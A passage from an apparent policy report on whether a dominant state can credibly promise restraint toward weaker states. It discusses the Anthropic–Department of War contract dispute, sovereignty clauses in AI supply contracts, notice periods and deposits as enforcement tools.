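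In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case up. In the meantime, the military can keep Claude out of its systems, but the exclusion does not cover the whole government. On 1 December, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reported that Anthropic was offering a cybersecurity model to approved public-sector teams.

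The dispute matters for a sovereignty clause, although it did not concern foreign territory. If a company trained its model to refuse to help take another country's land, the majority's reasoning would let the government exclude that company too. One president could put the clause in the contract, and a later president could demand its removal. A supplier's refusal therefore restrains a government only while the government tolerates it or cannot replace the supplier.

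The military may tolerate some limits. OpenAI says its own contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The difference may lie in the exact wording, or in who decides whether a use breaks the rules. Claude was also hard to replace immediately. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

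Courts may offer little protection in wartime, when a promise to leave others alone matters most. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the ban while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. A dominant state using force abroad could make the same argument against any company whose AI refused to take part.

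### A promise that allows demands for bases and mines

*Demonstrating Restraint* describes a promise that covers only threats to a country's survival, so even a perfectly credible version would not rule out most of the demands in this report. A president could keep it while pressing one neighbour for a naval base and another for a copper mine. The promise is also meant for adversaries strong enough to start a preventive war. Most weaker states could not start one, so a dominant state has less reason to offer them anything.

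A promise that covers only a weaker state's survival could make smaller demands more likely to succeed. In the earlier example of Finland in 1939, even a 5% chance of winning justified a war that would do 0.2 in damage, because the Finns expected to lose far more than a few islands. If only the islands had been at stake, worth perhaps 1, fighting would have been worth 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, and Finland would have done better to hand them over. A believable promise would remove one of the strongest reasons for refusing the dominant state a base, so weaker states would give up more, though there might be fewer wars.

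A sovereignty clause would protect weaker states more, since it would rule out seizing a province. But Denmark kept sovereignty over Greenland, and Ukraine kept ownership of its minerals, so an AI system bound by such a clause could still have helped draft both agreements. Military AI that obeyed international law would leave a similar gap for economic pressure.

### What a wider promise would have to say

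A promise to leave weaker states alone would protect their land, bases and resources only if it restricted the methods a dominant state could use to get them. The table lists what such a promise might contain.

| Possible term | Case that suggests it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No force or threat of force to obtain land, bases or resources | Greenland, January 2026 | The state may call an attack self-defence or law enforcement |
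| Long notice before cutting off essential supplies, including AI | Ukraine, March 2025 | The state may want to punish a real aggressor quickly |
| The host can end a base or mining agreement after a fixed notice period | The Greenland and Ukraine agreements, which have no end date | Investors need time to recover their costs |
| Small demands count together | A series of demands, each too small to justify resistance | Somebody must add up very different concessions |
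| An outside body decides whether the state has broken the promise | Venezuela, where the United States could veto any UN resolution | The body must be able to resist pressure itself |

The notice period removes the need to prove why a state withheld something. Suppose an ally would lose $10 billion a month without American AI and would need 24 months to find a substitute. A sudden cut-off would cost it $240 billion. With 18 months' notice, it would be without a substitute for only six months and would lose $60 billion. It would still be under pressure, but it could refuse a demand for a base that it valued at more than $60 billion.

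Deposits suit these smaller promises better than a promise about survival, because the dominant state would gain less by breaking them. If a mine was worth 5 to the dominant state, a deposit of 5 could be enough. But a breach would be harder to recognise than an invasion, because a government that signs a lease under pressure may publicly insist that it was willing. If judges recognised only half of such cases, the deposit would have to be at least 10, and it would still need to grow with the value of the mine.

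AI systems that refuse to help would protect weaker states less from coercive demands than from an invasion. A system can recognise a request to plan an attack on a capital, but it may not detect the coercion behind a request to draft a mining contract if an official made the threat in private.

A dominant state would also want exceptions to its promise. It might reasonably insist on the right to impose sanctions on a country that had invaded a neighbour. Patell and Guest worry that adversaries could exploit the American ability to make binding promises by demanding unreasonable ones, and they leave open how to prevent this. But each exception gives the dominant state room to argue later that its actions are allowed. An exception for law enforcement, for example, might have allowed the capture of Maduro.
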